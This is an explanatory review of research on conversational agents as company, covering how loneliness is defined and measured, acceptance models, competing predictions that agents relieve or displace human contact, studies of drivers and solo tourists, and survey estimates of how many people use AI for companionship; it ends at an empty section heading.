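# Conversational AI as Company: Loneliness, Acceptance and Emotional Dependence

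## Loneliness, agents that keep company, and two rival predictions

A conversational agent is software that holds a conversation in text or speech, with or without a physical body. Examples include ChatGPT, the voice assistants in smart speakers, the characters in companion apps and talking robots in care homes. Companies build many of these agents for tasks such as answering questions or finding a route. But some people also want an agent for company, which is part of why they use one in the car, on trips and at home.

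Researchers disagree about whether this company is good for users. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two conflicting sets of findings. In some studies, companion software reduces loneliness, gives emotional support and helps users feel heard. In others, users are lonelier, depend on the software in problematic ways and have less of a social life offline. Some of this conflict is probably only apparent. Researchers who ask people how they feel ten minutes after a chat measure something different from those who follow up a year later, so both can be right.

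### What loneliness is

In *Loneliness Research*, Perlman and Peplau (1984) define loneliness as the unpleasant experience of having social relationships that fall short, in number or quality, of what the person wants. People can therefore become lonely without losing any friends, because their wishes have changed, and people with very few contacts may not mind. Perlman and Peplau mention that old people who have been isolated all their lives report loneliness less often than those who have had more ties.

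Loneliness therefore differs from social isolation, which means having few contacts, whether or not a person feels lonely. According to the World Health Organization's news release *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), loneliness affects 1 in 6 people worldwide, and isolation affects up to 1 in 3 older adults. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a UK study of about 4,500 people who were isolated, lonely or both. Only around 9% were both, and most of the 4,500 felt lonely with no obvious shortage of contacts.

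That figure complicates the case for using conversational agents to treat loneliness. An agent gives its user one more thing to talk to, but many lonely people already have people to talk to. If an agent helps them, it must be through something about the conversation itself, because they don't lack a conversation partner. Human company does not automatically help either. *Alone in a Crowd* sent people notifications at random moments and asked whether they were with others, how lonely they felt and what emotions they had. Lonely moments went with lower well-being whether people were alone or with others, but the link was stronger when they were with others.

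Lonely people also differ in what they lack. The sociologist Robert Weiss proposed in 1973 that emotional loneliness comes from lacking an intimate attachment to someone they can confide in, and social loneliness from lacking a wider circle or community. He thought emotional loneliness was more acutely painful, while social loneliness felt more like rejection mixed with boredom. Perlman and Peplau noted that few people had tested the distinction by 1984, though researchers still use it. It is much easier to imagine software as a confidant available at any hour than as a choir, a football team or a friendly neighbourhood.

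Loneliness also varies in how long it lasts. Perlman and Peplau report that the psychologist Jeffrey Young distinguished passing lonely moods from the loneliness that follows a particular event, such as a divorce, a bereavement or a move to a new town, and both of these from chronic loneliness, which he defined as two years or more without satisfactory relationships. Few people had worried about passing moods. Perlman and Peplau wanted helpers to concentrate on people whose lives had just changed, before their loneliness became chronic. Momentary loneliness, a term that recurs in studies of AI, means how lonely a person feels right now, rather than over weeks or months.

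### How researchers measure it

Researchers measure loneliness with questionnaires because it can't be seen from outside. The best known is the UCLA (University of California, Los Angeles) Loneliness Scale. In the copy that UCLA publishes, people rate how often statements such as "I lack companionship" and "No one really knows me well" are true of them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). None of the statements contains the word "lonely", which helps with people who would rather not apply it to themselves.

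Large surveys often use a three-question version, which asks how often people feel left out, isolated from others and short of companionship. Each answer scores 1 to 3, so totals run from 3 to 9. Other surveys ask one direct question about loneliness. Chamberlain, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *Single-item versus scale*, compared the two methods in 43,235 middle-aged and older Canadians. Similar shares counted as lonely, 24% on the single question and 23% on the three-item scale, but they were often different people. Only 14% of the sample counted as lonely on both measures, while 19% did on just one.

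None of these questionnaires was designed with chatbots in mind, so someone who talks to a companion app every night has to decide whether they "lack companionship". If they count the app, their loneliness score falls even though their relationships with other people have not changed. Whether that is a measurement error or a real improvement depends on what one thinks loneliness is.

Researchers measure momentary loneliness with shorter, more direct items. In *Sustained High‐Loneliness States in Persistent Depressive Disorder*, people rated the statement "At the moment I feel lonely" on a phone slider from 0 to 100. Such ratings shift within the day. Scores on the full UCLA scale are much more stable. In *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*, Russell (1996) reported a correlation of .73 between scores a year apart, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that everyone kept the same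 rank.

This is why a fall after one chat differs from a fall over months. A lower slider score after a conversation means that the person feels less lonely at that moment, though the feeling may return by the next morning. People usually change how they judge their relationships slowly, and a lower UCLA score after six months means that this judgement has changed. A user could get real relief every evening for a year and still finish with the score they started with. For this reason, *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026), a study of a voice companion for older adults, used the three-item loneliness scale and, separately, two questions about how connected participants felt at that moment.

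One team uses a 3-to-9 scale and another a slider, so researchers compare results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose scores on the three-item scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, and people who talked to an agent end up 1 point lower than people who did not. The standardised effect is then half a standard deviation, or 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When researchers relate two measures instead of comparing two groups, they report a standardised coefficient, which is how many standard deviations one measure differs when the other is one standard deviation higher.

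Another sample would have produced a slightly different number, so careful researchers add a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Zhang and colleagues surveyed users of the companion platform Character.AI twice, about a year apart. People who used it more intensively at the start also did so later, with a coefficient of 0.43 and an interval from 0.31 to 0.54. The whole range is well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation. People who had confided more in their chatbots at the start later used them slightly more for companionship, with a coefficient of 0.08 and an interval from −0.02 to 0.17. That range includes zero, so the data are compatible with either a weak link or none.

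### The agents

Some people talk to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT for company. Companion apps are conversational agents that companies sell as a friend, a partner or a character to talk to. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes companion apps by their emotional purpose. They offer friendship or romance and may start the conversation, for example by asking "How are you feeling". The paper cites 2.5 million active users for Replika, one of the best-known apps, and 660 million users for the Chinese service XiaoIce.

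Companion chatbots are easier to distinguish from other chatbots by how they are sold than by how people use them. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) defines AI companionship as requiring both an agent designed to simulate intimate social connection and a user whose interactions with it continue over time and matter emotionally. An app can meet the first condition without the second. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users described their chatbots as tools or assistants about as often as they described them as supportive companions.

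Voice devices such as the Amazon Echo can provide company themselves or connect someone with other people, and studies do not always separate the two. Bennett describes a man in his sixties, living alone, who received an Echo in a research project and used it to video-call his niece while she was at work on her combine harvester. He was delighted, but the company he enjoyed was his niece's, which the Echo provided only by connecting the call.

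In-car agents are voice assistants for navigation, music, calls and, increasingly, open conversation. The setting is unusual because drivers' eyes and hands are busy while their ears are free, often for hours, and they are often alone.

Social robots have bodies, but not all of them talk. PARO, a robotic seal for older people, has no language. ElliQ, a desktop robot with a screen, makes small talk, gives reminders and encourages its owner to contact family and friends. It also speaks unprompted, and *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024) reports that some users have found this annoying. The earliest autonomous conversational robot for older people in the paper's review recognised 300 Japanese words, with 47% accuracy. For years afterwards, robots in such studies mostly followed fixed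 scripts or had a person secretly controlling them from another room. Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text that can reply on any subject, changed that within a few years. A disappointing result with a scripted robot is therefore only weak evidence that a present-day one would disappoint too.

### Why company makes people accept an agent

The standard account of why people take up a technology comes from research on office software. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, studied 152 users of four programs and found that people tended to use a program more if they believed it was useful and easy to use. Perceived usefulness correlated more strongly with both current use (.63) and the use people expected to make of the program (.85) than perceived ease of use did (.45 and .59). The Technology Acceptance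 Model, which grew from this work, holds that design features shape these two beliefs, the beliefs shape the intention to use the technology, and intention leads to use. Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023), in *Technology Acceptance Model*, report that the model explains, on average, about 40% of the variance in acceptance between people.

Company fits badly into this scheme. A technology is "useful", in Davis's sense, if it improves one's performance, and a widower chatting with a robot over supper has no performance to improve. Researchers have accounted for company by adding to the list of reasons. *Assessing acceptance of assistive social agent technology by older adults* (2010) introduced the Almere model, which keeps usefulness and ease of use and adds variables about social interaction. Its developers tested it with three agents in care facilities and older people's homes. The model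 accounted for 59–79% of the variance in the intention to use the agents and 49–59% of the variance in actual use. Researchers still use its scales, which measure, among other things, how much people enjoy an agent and how sociable they find it.

More recent work suggests that company might encourage people to use an agent by making it more enjoyable. In *A sequential explanatory mixed-methods study on the acceptance of a social robot* (2026), Chinese primary school pupils practised spoken English with a robot. The more they enjoyed it, the more they intended to use it again (a standardised coefficient of 0.27), whereas usefulness had no clear direct effect (0.08). Pupils who enjoyed the robot more also found it warmer, more socially present and more humanlike. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) reports a similar direct link with enjoyment (0.25) for plainer software, among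 students using chatbots in academic work. Alternatively, company may be a kind of usefulness. *Intimate Strangers by Design* cites earlier research in which a stronger sense of social presence made people rate a companion as more useful and recommend it more readily for isolated people.

All this concerns acceptance, the willingness to use a technology or have it around. People can accept an agent for its company without becoming less lonely. For example, Irfan and colleagues cite findings that lonelier people are more willing to buy a companion robot, yet older adults tend to think such a robot could not make them feel less lonely.

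### The relief prediction

One prediction is that agents will relieve loneliness. The reasoning starts from experiments in the 1990s in which people applied social manners to ordinary computers. Reeves and Nass (1996) found that people rated a computer's performance more favourably when they entered the rating on that computer than on another one, much as people are more polite about someone's work when speaking to that person. The resulting theory, Computers Are Social Actors, holds that people automatically respond socially to machines, even when they would deny that a machine deserves it.

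Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, closely repeated the politeness experiment and did not find the original effect, which counts against the strongest form of the theory. A desktop computer taught participants twenty facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated it, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. In the original study, with ten students in each group, the average ratings were 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. In Heyselaar's study, with 132 participants, both averages were 5.7, a standardised difference of −0.03. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to new technology and do so less as they get used to it, and warns that the same may happen with chatbots and robots.

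This result is strong evidence against the idea that every computer triggers a social response. It is weaker evidence against the relief prediction for chatbots, because Heyselaar followed the original procedure and removed every human touch from the computer, which had no voice, never said "I" and never used the participant's name. Companion apps have all these features. The warning about novelty is more serious. As *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out, the original experiments involved single sessions with simple machines, so they cannot show how people will treat an agent that remembers them and talks to them daily. Some researchers now think that people gradually learn separate habits for dealing with machines, a view that *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarises. Those habits could be warmer or colder than the ones they replace.

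The next step in the argument is that lonely people anthropomorphise more than others, meaning that they more readily attribute human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. The reasoning is that people short of company look for it in more places. If so, the people with the most to gain from a machine's company would also be the quickest to find it. This is a separate hypothesis. Lonely people's willingness to buy robots is consistent with it but does not establish it, since they might want a robot without seeing anything human in it.

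The last is feeling heard, the sense that one's words were received with attention, understanding and respect. De Freitas and colleagues think this accounts for most of the reduction in loneliness. They point to a four-week programme in which trained callers phoned people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and the people became less lonely. Those callers were human, but if relief depends on feeling heard, and software can produce that feeling without hearing as a human does, then software should bring relief too. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in short experiments that varied how empathetic a chatbot was.

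### The displacement prediction

The other line of thought starts from the function of loneliness. Perlman and Peplau call it "a painful warning signal" that something is wrong with a person's relationships. *All the Lonely People*, a review of research on loneliness and work, compares it to physical pain, which makes people protect an injury. Someone who feels lonely in a new job has a reason to talk to colleagues. If an agent takes the feeling away at home each evening, the newcomer no longer feels the discomfort that would have prompted those conversations, and the colleagues remain strangers.

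Agents can also displace human contact simply by taking up time. The social displacement hypothesis, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, is roughly that heavier use leaves less time and attention for other people, and that well-being suffers because human relationships offer things an agent may not, such as reciprocity and shared experience. Agents can displace confiding too, since someone who has already talked through a worry with an app may never bring it to a sister or a friend.

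De Freitas and colleagues also start from the idea that loneliness is an urge to seek connection, and add that people may turn to companion apps when human company is not available. The two predictions diverge on this point. An agent may displace no human contact for a housebound woman whose friends have died, but a great deal for a shy student in a hall full of other students. *All the Lonely People* describes a cycle in which persistent loneliness feeds helplessness and withdrawal, so that it no longer prompts people to seek company. Relieving it might then do little harm, and might even help if a person who feels slightly better finds it easier to go out.

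(The claim that it would be wrong to quiet the signal, even if users were content, is a moral one and needs separate treatment.)

### What would count as evidence

The relief prediction gains support if people who use an agent become less lonely than similar people who do something else. The support is stronger if the difference lasts and goes along with feeling heard. Lasting relief should show in a questionnaire such as the UCLA scale, not only in ratings taken as the chat ends. The prediction loses support if using an agent relieves loneliness no more than another pleasant activity does, or if the benefit fades with the novelty.

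To test the displacement prediction, researchers also have to measure how much time people spend with other people and how much they confide in them. The prediction gains support if human contact falls because of the agent and loneliness later rises or fails to improve. Steady or growing human contact among people who use an agent heavily for months would count against the prediction, at least for people like them.

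Much of the available evidence falls short of these tests. A chat that lowers loneliness for an evening doesn't rule out displacement, which would take weeks or months to show. Surveys in which heavy users are lonelier don't demonstrate displacement either, because lonely people may have gone to the agent in the first place. Even when researchers follow the same people for a year, a third factor such as illness or a lost job can both increase chatbot use and reduce human contact. Random assignment deals with that problem because chance alone decides who gets the agent, but few people will let a researcher decide whom or what they talk to for a year. The two predictions can also both be true of the same person, who may feel better after each chat but see friends less over time.

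The results also depend heavily on the comparison condition, which is what participants who did not get the agent did instead. If they did nothing, the agent's measured effect includes whatever a pleasant break and a bit of attention would have done anyway. An active comparison condition gives them something to do as well. De Freitas and colleagues used several conditions: some participants did nothing, some watched videos online, some talked with a person, and some talked with a chatbot that they believed to be a person. Doing better than the videos suggests that the conversation offers more than distraction. Matching the person is much harder, although it matters that the person in an online experiment is a stranger rather than an old friend. For displacement, the right comparison is whatever the user would otherwise have done that evening, and only the user can guess whether that was phoning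 a friend or watching two more hours of television.

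## What drivers and tourists travelling alone say about an agent's company

People who travel alone may go without company for an hour on the motorway or a fortnight abroad, but they can now talk to an agent in their car or on their phone. Some of them say that it is good company. Much of the evidence comes from interviews, mostly in studies of something else, such as how to keep drivers awake or tourists satisfied.

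### Two minutes of talk on a test track

In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a talking agent could keep people alert in a car that mostly drives itself. The person in the driver's seat has little to do, but must take over when prompted, and earlier research found people getting sleepy after as little as 15 minutes. Forty people, 57 years old on average, each spent about 55 minutes in a converted Renault on a closed circuit in Australia. For the first half hour, they watched short documentaries and took over the driving three times when prompted. Then the screen was turned off and the car drove the same three-minute lap seven times.

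On the sixth lap, 25 of the 40 drivers heard a voice agent called Zoe, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, through their headphones. It introduced itself as their driving companion and talked with them for 120 seconds, asking how alert they felt and whether they had noticed any wildlife near the track. The other 15 drove in silence.

The drivers rated their sleepiness three times on a scale from 1 to 9, where higher means sleepier. The average across both groups rose from 3.15 before the drive to 4.29 at the start of the fifth lap, and the groups did not differ significantly up to then. By the start of the seventh lap, the drivers who had talked to Zoe were less sleepy than at the start of the fifth, and significantly less sleepy than the control group. Some of them had smiled, laughed or joked with Zoe on camera, and a few tried to get it talking again after its two minutes were up.

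This is decent evidence that a short chat briefly wakes a drowsy person up. The last rating came about a minute after the conversation ended, so the effect could have worn off by the next lap. Because the comparison was silence, a quiz on the radio might have worked just as well.

Talk can help a drowsy driver even when it isn't very companionable. In *Stimulating Conversation*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had people drive a simulator down a dull motorway while talking to what they believed was a prototype digital assistant. Software could not yet manage such a conversation, so a professional actor played the assistant from a nearby laboratory. The actor's opening remarks were practical, about a three o'clock meeting, a reminder to buy milk and some congestion ahead. Participants kept their lane more steadily than when they drove without the assistant, and they reacted earlier to a pedestrian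 beside a parked car.

### What those drivers wanted from an agent

After the drive, Cockram and colleagues interviewed both groups. People named safety, entertainment and companionship as benefits, and the paper gives reduced loneliness as an example of companionship. But the researchers did not measure anyone's loneliness. The remark most relevant to loneliness came from a 72-year-old woman, who thought an agent like Zoe would help "if you were just travelling alone". She was imagining this benefit, because she was in the control group and had completed all seven laps without Zoe, meeting it only in a demonstration afterwards.

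Nobody in the study was travelling alone. A safety driver sat beside every participant, and participants were told not to talk to this person during the trial. This is an odd setting for judging an agent's company, because the silence may have made Zoe more welcome to participants than if they had been alone, or the safety driver's presence may have made them self-conscious.

Some participants described something like company. One compared the agent to bringing a passenger along. A 33-year-old woman who had talked to Zoe on the track said it felt good that "someone else is here to help me". Another woman, aged 31, said it was much like having someone sitting next to her, but she would not call it entertainment.

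Cockram and colleagues drew three profiles from the interviews, using the videos and sleepiness ratings as a check. Safety-first drivers want short prompts about the road and no chatter. Entertainment-seekers want games, music and novelty, and accept the safety benefit as a bonus. Drivers who want social connection look for warmth and a sense that somebody is with them. The researchers match this last group with companion apps such as Replika, and suggest that drivers should be able to switch between modes. They call the profiles archetypes because people mixed them and moved between them during a single drive. They don't say how many people fitted each one, so the study shows that some drivers want company from a car, but not what share of drivers do.

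The profiles do help to explain a gap in acceptance. Participants agreed almost unanimously that Zoe could keep a driver alert, yet they differed widely on whether they wanted it in their own cars. In the terms of the Technology Acceptance Model, they found it useful, and for some of them that was not enough. (The agreement is a little softer than it sounds. The interviewers explained what Zoe was for before asking whether it had affected people's alertness, and those who agreed included people from the control group, who had never heard it while drowsy.)

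Several people rejected the agent outright. An 82-year-old woman found it annoying and "like a computer box". A 38-year-old man said that Zoe had woken him up, but that talking to a language model was weird and "you don't really get anything out of it". Someone else would accept a check every 20 minutes if it lasted "two or three minutes, nothing more".

Other complaints were about this particular agent. One man wanted to talk about American politics, but Zoe kept returning to the wildlife. The researchers had tied every topic to the drive and discouraged free-form chat because they worried about distracting people. A more capable and less restricted agent might satisfy him. It would probably not help people who dislike talking to machines at all, and we can't tell from the study how large that group is. Zoe was also a poor test of companionship, because the people who most wanted a companion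 got two minutes of questions about the scenery.

### A face on the dashboard

A smaller study came closer to the situation of a lonely driver, because the drivers had no researcher beside them. In *Beyond Voice Assistants*, Li, Urquhart and colleagues (2024) asked ten people in China to drive a production car on real roads for about 27 minutes. The car had NOMI, a small ball-shaped robot on the dashboard that turns towards whoever is speaking and shows facial expressions on a round screen. A blanket covered the robot for the first half of the route, so drivers only heard the voice assistant until the robot was uncovered for the second half.

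When asked whether the robot NOMI had improved the drive, several drivers brought up company without much prompting. One woman described squeezing past a queue of cars outside a shopping mall, where she would normally want her boyfriend in the passenger seat. She said the robot made her feel fairly secure, like having someone with her. A man in his early fifties compared it to "a pet or a child that won't bother you", which keeps you company if you want to talk and otherwise sits quietly. Another man felt accompanied because NOMI looked at him while he spoke.

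The clearest statement about loneliness came from the participant the researchers describe as the most lukewarm. He thought the assistant was much like one he already knew, only with a robot's appearance. Yet he said that its nodding and changing expressions really helped to "alleviate the loneliness of driving alone". His scepticism gives the remark some weight, since he was evidently not just being polite.

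Drivers heard the same voice assistant in both halves, so any company added in the second half seems to have come from seeing the robot. On five-point scales, average engagement rose from 1.6 to 3.0 once the blanket came off, and stress fell from 2.1 to 1.6. However, the robot was always hidden first, so by the second half drivers had had a quarter of an hour to get used to an unfamiliar car, which might have lowered their stress anyway. They also knew what the researchers had just changed. This study didn't use a loneliness scale either.

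The need for company in a car also depends on how people drive. Li and colleagues first interviewed 30 users of ordinary in-car voice assistants in four countries. An American researcher who commuted almost an hour each way, through farmland with few other cars, loved her assistant, mostly for changing the music. In Japan, where trains are good and drives often short, several people saw little need for one, including a person who rented cars only for outings with friends and talked with them on the way.

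When the researchers asked the 30 participants about concerns, some mentioned distraction, and a few mentioned cameras or recorded conversations. One man saw no danger at first, but after several leading questions he said that NOMI's cute looks might lower his guard and get him to reveal private details. Because he was prompted, his answer is weak evidence that drivers worry about this. The effect he described is still plausible, since other drivers had already said that NOMI made them want to talk.

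### How much small talk drivers want, and how much they make

Experiments that vary what the agent talks about can separate the effects of sociability from those of usefulness. *An Exploratory Study on the Impacts of Voice-Based Conversational Agents* (Shin, Ko and colleagues, 2025) compared task, social, companion and control agents in a driving simulator. The agents differed in whether they made small talk and whether they talked about tasks, and all but the control spoke without being prompted. Drivers felt more intimacy with the agents that made small talk and more pressure from those that brought up tasks.

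Experienced drivers preferred small talk, while novices preferred the control agent, perhaps because driving takes more of a novice's attention. The experienced drivers wanted small talk to avoid sleepiness or boredom, so they may have felt closer to the agent and liked it for its conversation without having been lonely beforehand.

In *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025), 40 people drove a simulator three times: without an agent, with one that spoke only scripted lines, and with a ChatGPT-based agent called CARA. Of the 39 people with a recorded first choice, 25 preferred CARA, 12 preferred no agent and 2 preferred the scripted one. People also drove more steadily with CARA and placed more emotional trust in it than in the scripted agent. Their mood was slightly better with CARA, but not by enough to rule out chance.

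The researchers then sorted 251 things that drivers had said to CARA. The largest group was 98 general questions, on topics from the weather in Jamaica to the degree needed to become an astronaut. Another 63 were about traffic, directions or the road. Only 18, or 7%, were small talk or personal thoughts. One driver said they missed painting, and another asked whether CARA ever wished it could leave the car.

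That share probably understates how sociable people were. CARA also offered sympathy after incidents on the road, such as another driver honking, and the count of 251 excludes 53 replies to those messages and 92 follow-ups. Even so, drivers who could have talked about anything mostly asked for information. People who spend an hour with a new gadget in a laboratory tend to try out what it can do, and they might talk differently on their tenth lonely drive home. Asking an agent idle questions may also be a form of company, much like reading out road signs to each other on a long drive.

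### Tourists, with and without companions

People who travel alone may have less need for artificial company than the term "solo travel" suggests. A solo traveller is commonly defined as someone who arrives alone, and many then spend part of the trip with people they meet. They often choose to travel alone for the freedom and the time to themselves. Loneliness depends on the company a person wants, so someone who has gone abroad to be alone for a week may not feel lonely eating dinner alone.

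Solo travellers often lack someone to share decisions with. Eight people aged 22 to 32 sent a researcher messages during their trips, mostly in Europe, about moments when they struggled to decide or felt unsure. Their messages included loneliness and the wish to meet people, as well as the exhaustion of having to choose everything themselves, such as where to have breakfast when the internet connection is bad. The same researcher collected 860 Reddit comments about solo travel, in which practical logistics was the most prominent theme, ahead of emotional matters. Eight young volunteers don't represent solo travellers in general, and difficult decisions were bound to feature in their messages because they were asked to report them. But the messages suggest that a travel companion, human or artificial, is useful in large part for helping to decide where to go next.

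Interviews from early 2021 deal more directly with loneliness on trips. The fifteen interviewees, aged 24 on average, had all used a travel chatbot in the previous two years. These chatbots included assistants on Chinese booking sites and characters at tourist attractions, such as a Beijing temple's robot monk, which answers philosophical questions. All fifteen said tourists tend to turn to such chatbots when lonely, and nine talked about the possibility of becoming friends with one.

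Some of the loneliness they described arises when tourists fall out with the friends or relatives they are travelling with and feel excluded. Most of the interviewees were reluctant to talk about such feelings with the people around them because they didn't want to spread a bad mood, which isn't a risk with a chatbot. This resembles the shift from confiding in friends to confiding in an agent. On a shared holiday, that could be tactful and keep the evening pleasant, but it could also mean that a friend never finds out what went wrong.

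Some of the same people found it eerie not to know whether a human or a machine was answering. Some feared getting hooked on a perfect virtual friend and losing their skill with real people, who are less predictable. Most worried about privacy, and one suspected that companies would use the chats to charge existing customers more.

The interviewers turned these answers into an extended version of the Technology Acceptance Model. In this model, lonely tourists want to use a chatbot more, partly because they see it as more human. But the more human it seems, the more anxious they may become about it, and anxiety makes the chatbot seem less useful and harder to use. A designer who follows this model would add warmth only up to some point. The model consists of ten hypotheses, though, and the fifteen interviews that suggested them can't also confirm them. All fifteen tourists had already chosen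 to use a travel chatbot, and the interviews were about loneliness, so their unanimity about loneliness is not very surprising. Their chatbots could also answer only basic questions.

Travellers now have a much better conversational partner in ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT as a Real-Time Travel Companion*, Tedjakusuma and Kulachai (2026) surveyed 502 Indonesians who had used ChatGPT during a recent leisure trip, not just to plan it. They asked whether ChatGPT gave useful information, saved time and effort, and provided what the paper calls social support. This meant making people feel supported when unsure, reassuring them, being available for advice and making them feel "less alone when dealing with travel-related problems".

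Support was the best predictor of how confident people felt about their decisions on the trip, with a standardised coefficient of 0.51, compared with 0.28 for saved time and effort and 0.12 for useful information. More confident travellers felt happier about the destination, and happier travellers were more satisfied. Tedjakusuma and Kulachai conclude that tourism firms should treat ChatGPT less as an information desk and more as a supportive companion.

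The ranking may partly reflect overlap between the questions. Feeling reassured about decisions is nearly the same as feeling confident about them. The two scales correlate at 0.78, which is slightly too high for them to count as distinct by one of the paper's own tests, although the paper reports that they pass it. They do pass a second test of distinctness. Everyone also answered all the questions in a single sitting, so people who simply like ChatGPT, or had a lovely holiday, could have given high marks throughout.

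Feeling less alone with a problem is different from feeling less lonely. A father travelling with two tired children when their ferry is cancelled is alone with the problem, but he may want time to himself. The survey does not separate solo travellers from those who travelled with others, so it can't show whether solo travellers valued the support more.

### What such interviews can settle

Interviews are good at finding out why people enjoy an agent's company. The drivers in China gave reasons besides the in-car agent's conversation, including its gaze and expressions and feeling less frightened in traffic. A questionnaire with a box for "companionship" would have missed these. Interviews can also find out why people refuse to use an agent, which usage records can't, because people who dislike talking to machines have no conversations on record.

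Drivers and tourists travelling alone also mean different things by company. For a drowsy driver it is something that keeps them awake, for a nervous driver something that makes the road less threatening, and for a tired tourist a second opinion about dinner. Only some of this has to do with loneliness, so an agent could provide the rest without making a person any less lonely.

People are badly placed to judge whether an agent reduces their loneliness, or by how much. The driver who said that the robot eased the loneliness of driving alone had not made the same drive with the radio on instead, so he had no direct comparison. He may be right, but he was talking to the people who had just shown him the robot, and he had spent less than an hour with it. His account does establish that the experience occurs, and that it can occur in someone who is not especially taken with the technology.

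A direct test would not be hard to run. People who regularly drive alone could rate their momentary loneliness on a slider before and after each long drive, with each day randomly assigned to either a podcast or an agent they could talk to. A podcast is a useful comparison because many drivers would choose one anyway. One participant on the Australian track said that a podcast or music was normally enough to keep him engaged. If the agent reduced loneliness no more than the podcast did, drivers might still prefer it, but for other reasons.

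### Why a trip may differ from daily life

A trip's limited length affects both what an agent can do for a lonely traveller and what harm it can do. Much of the loneliness on a trip is a passing mood or comes from being away from people the traveller will soon see again. Relief for an evening, or until the flight home, may be all the traveller needs.

The risks also look smaller. A tourist on a week's trip has little time to become dependent on an agent or lose touch with friends. For someone driving alone, the agent mainly replaces the radio, or perhaps a hands-free call to a friend. Driving adds the risk that an absorbing conversation takes attention from the road. CARA's drivers drove more steadily, but they could choose when to talk, because CARA spoke only when they called it, except to comment on road incidents.

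Some problems are worse on a trip, however. Many solo travellers go partly to meet strangers, and those meetings often start with a small question, such as which bus to take, where to eat or whether the museum is open. An agent answers faster than the person at the next table in the hostel, so the conversation with that person may never begin. Each unasked question is a tiny loss, but a trip offers unusually many chances to meet people this way, and they end when the trip does.

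On short trips, people also meet the agent when it is new and go home before it becomes repetitive. If social responses to technology weaken with familiarity, as Heyselaar suspects, then an hour on a test track or a week abroad will make the agent seem better company than it would over a longer period. One of Zoe's drivers wondered how long anyone could keep up a surface-level conversation with a robot and still be engaged.

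The boundary between a trip and daily life is not very firm. A tourist who found ChatGPT reassuring in Bali still has it on the same phone at home. A car journey is short, but a commuter may make it 400 times a year, and a taxi or lorry driver spends the working day in the vehicle. For these drivers an in-car agent is a daily companion, and the relevant evidence comes from people who have used such companions for months.

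## How many people use agents for company, and who they are

The drivers and tourists who liked an agent's company took part in small studies, so their remarks can't show how many other people want such company. Large surveys and records of conversations give better estimates, but these range from about 2% to 72%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

### Adults

The best recent figures for adults come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. In the survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots. Of these users, 8% said they ever used them "for companionship" and 20% "for emotional support or advice", which is 4% and 10% of all adults. Far more adults used chatbots to search for information (42%) or for fun (25%).

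These figures are generous because the word "ever" includes anyone who tried it once. But people may also be reluctant to report using AI for companionship, even in an online questionnaire. Advice is easier to admit to, and someone who only wanted help with a tense email to a relative could honestly say yes to the question about advice. Pew recruits its panel at random, but only about 3% of the people it first approached answered this survey. Weighting can correct for a shortage of young people, but it can do little if lonely people are more or less willing than others to take part.

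Elon University found a much higher figure. According to its news release *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of US adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. These interactions include entertainment and relationship advice as well as romantic conversations, according to a second release, *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions*. The 27% is therefore more comparable to Pew's figures for fun and advice than to its figure for companionship.

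A third of Elon's group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider their AI a friend. That is roughly twice Pew's 4%. Perhaps people find it easier to call a chatbot a friend than to say they use it for companionship. The samples also differ. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) used online panels run by the polling firm YouGov, whose members may be keener on technology than most people.

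### Teenagers and young adults

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for young people, and found that 72% had used an "AI companion" at least once. According to the California School Boards Association's summary, *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% did so daily.

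The survey defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Journalists disagreed about what this covered. Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) contrasts companions with AI assistants and homework tools, while Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) counts ChatGPT and Claude as companions. Education Week (2025) reported that Robb wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ChatGPT, which would have inflated the figure.

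Teenagers can also use a companion app without wanting company. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (Common Sense Media, 2025) reports that many were curious or wanted entertainment, and that only about a third of teenagers had used companions for social interaction and relationships. Pew asked teenagers what they used AI for instead of which products they used, and found that 16% used it for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). Pew's figures are probably a better guide to how many American teenagers get company from AI.

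In the largest recent survey of young people, Gallup questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Gault also writes that 33% "said they had an AI companion", which is a stronger claim, because someone who once chatted with ChatGPT out of boredom has used AI as a companion but doesn't have one. In most countries, those who had used AI as a companion were more likely to rate the quality of the companionship as medium than as either high or low. Almost half of Australian users rated it highly, compared with 12% of Polish users.

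### Records of conversations

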